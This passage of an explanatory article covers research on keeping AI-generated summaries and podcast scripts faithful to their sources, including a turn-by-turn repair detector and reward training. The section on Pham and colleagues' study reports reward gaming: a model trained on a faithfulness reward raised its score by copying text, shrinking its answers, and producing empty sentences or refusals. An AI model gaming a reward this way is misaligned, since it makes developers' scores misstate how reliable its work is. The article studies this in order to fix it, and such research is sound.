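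Less randomness in choosing words seems to reduce unsupported additions. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had four small models write one-sentence summaries, then used a program to score how well the sources supported them. On news articles, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 83.6 out of 100 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 67.3 when it sampled each token at random according to its probability. Beam search, which develops several candidate sentences at once and keeps the most probable, scored 86.1.

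Researchers could test whether one temperature setting limits all three faults by running one current model on the same abstracts at several temperatures and checking the output for additions and for changes in scope or certainty. Many users couldn't apply the answer, though, because their chatbots don't let them change the temperature.

Some chatbots let users choose how long the model reasons, but more reasoning isn't a dependable way to keep a summary faithful. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested eight reasoning strategies and three models built to reason before answering. The strategies often brought summaries closer to reference summaries but could make them less faithful to the source. The reasoning models tended to write summaries that were more faithful but less like the references. Letting these models reason for longer didn't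 reliably improve their summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source.

### Repairing a podcast turn by turn

Dutta and colleagues built a system called catch-n-repair that corrects a podcast script while a model is still writing it:

1. The generating model writes one turn of the dialogue.
2. A smaller model, the detector, compares the turn with the source document and labels it faithful or unfaithful.
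3. If the turn is unfaithful, the generating model rewrites it using only facts stated in the document.
4. The corrected turn goes into the script, and the dialogue continues from there.

Correcting each turn immediately matters because one unsupported remark can lead to more, as in the podcast about Mars. The method also works with commercial models because it needs only the text they produce.

The researchers trained the detector, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on scripts that a larger Llama model wrote with deliberate additions and then graded turn by turn. On 3,039 turns held out of training, the detector's F1 score was 79.9% for faithful turns and 67.3% for unfaithful ones. F1 combines the share of a category's turns that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. These scores and the numbers of faithful and unfaithful turns imply that the detector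 caught about 73% of the unfaithful turns and that about 38% of its warnings were false alarms.

A false alarm makes the generating model rewrite a turn that was already faithful. The system also adds each repaired turn to the script without checking it again. The detector accepts only about 32,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the end of very long documents, and a faithful turn about the last few pages could look unsupported.

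They tested the system on 20 documents of the kinds used in training and 20 of unfamiliar kinds, such as texts on business practices. GPT-4o graded the scripts from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the smallest of the five generating models and for GPT-4o itself.

| Model | Documents | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Familiar | 4.1 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| | Unfamiliar | 3.7 → 4.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
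| GPT-4o | Familiar | 4.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| | Unfamiliar | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.7 → 4.6 |

Faithfulness rose for all five models, including when Qwen2.5 72B graded the results, and most losses in coverage were no more than 0.2 points. On familiar documents, though, Qwen2.5 14B gained only 0.1 points of faithfulness and lost 0.3 of coverage, which is a poor trade for a listener who wants to know what a document contains. With 20 documents in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers wanted the repaired dialogue to sound natural, but they scored only faithfulness and coverage, so it isn't clear whether listeners would notice the repairs.

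### Rewarding models for faithfulness

Catch-n-repair leaves the generating model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to be more faithful by rewarding it for claims the source supports, much as they reward chatbots for answers people like. Typically, a program checks whether the source supports each sentence, and the reward is the share of sentences that pass.

Ye and colleagues used two checkers because any single one makes mistakes. They had a model write two nearly identical summaries of a document, scored both with each checker, and kept the pair only if the checkers agreed on which was better. They then trained the model to prefer the better summary. The two summaries differed by only a few words, so the model was more likely to learn from the error than from differences in style. The researchers report that faithfulness scores improved across several models and that small models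 matched much larger ones. But requiring the checkers to agree doesn't help with faults that both miss, such as a change of emphasis.

A model can also raise its score just by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, demonstrated this with small models that answered questions from supplied passages. In one set of questions, the sentences Qwen3.5 9B had written itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it had copied. If a is the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is:

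R = a + ρ(c − a)

Suppose the passages support 90% of the sentences the model writes itself and 98% of those it copies. If the model goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 80%, its reward rises from 93.2% to 96.4%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

This is roughly what happened when the researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B. In the table, an "empty" sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

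| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the reward alone, the model's answers scored almost perfectly for faithfulness but shrank to 14 words. The penalties stopped the increase in copying but led to emptier answers and more refusals. Judged only by the reward, all three kinds of training would seem to have worked.

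Pham and colleagues' solution is to reward a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. They also score each sentence separately, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences in a sample of answers from one model (24.8%, down from 33.2%).

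The method counts even a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, and the trained models were less likely to decline questions that the passages didn't answer. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and none of the tests involved summaries, where a model has no question to repeat but can still copy.

### When copying helps

Copying is desirable for some purposes. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reuse the wording of their sources. In a test with passages that contradicted common knowledge, their version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer supported by the passage for 92.6% of questions, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tried with that model. The training needed only 365 examples.

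Copying whole sentences from the source keeps their hedges, and it may suit a lawyer who wants the main terms of a contract. But a patient who asks for plain language would get the jargon back. Copying also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A summary of the asthma study that copied only its last sentence, "Six participants stopped because of headaches", would badly misrepresent the study.

### Developers' published rules

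Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Faithfulness to intent means doing what the user wants, which can conflict with faithfulness to a document. Someone who asks for a punchy post about the asthma study may be willing to drop the study's hedges. Honesty is also one of the five values, so a model has to weigh that request against the risk of misleading the post's readers.

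Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or misleading framing. This covers some faults that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss. But the rule is about attempts to mislead, so it doesn't cover a "may" that the model drops out of habit. Anthropic also wants Claude to express no more confidence than it has, but a summary has to convey the researchers' confidence, which may differ from Claude's.

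### Citations and human review

A citation helps a reader check a claim but doesn't guarantee that the source supports it. Long and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for citations with one that tied the question to the supplied text. Asking for citations raised the average support score by 3 to 9 points out of 100 for three models but lowered it by 17 for the fourth. Prompts that told models to copy from the text scored higher than both of these prompts for all four models.

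A link to the exact passage is more useful than a link to a 50-page report, because the reader doesn't have to search for the evidence. But few people in the Reuters Institute's survey regularly clicked through to the original story. Links also don't help readers spot omissions, because omitted material has no sentence to attach a link to. Pham and colleagues cite a study of AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

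A person who compares the whole rewrite with its source can look for all five faults, but this uses time the tool was supposed to save. If an editor needed a minute to check each turn of a 100-turn podcast, the review would take an hour and 40 minutes, possibly longer than reading the source. If ten turns were unfaithful and Dutta and colleagues' detector did as well as in its test, it would flag about 29 turns, including seven of the ten. An editor who checked only the flagged turns would finish in about half an hour but miss the other three.

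Three small errors might be acceptable in a student's revision podcast, but not in a newspaper's podcast if one of them is an invented quote. The newspaper's editor could check every turn the detector flagged, plus every quotation, number and claim about a named person.

Editors are also much more likely to notice that a rewrite has left out a harm, such as headaches, if they note the source's main finding, limits and harms before opening the rewrite. Certainty is harder to review because even careful readers often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. A rule such as keeping the source's verb and hedge for its main finding would be easier for editors to apply consistently.
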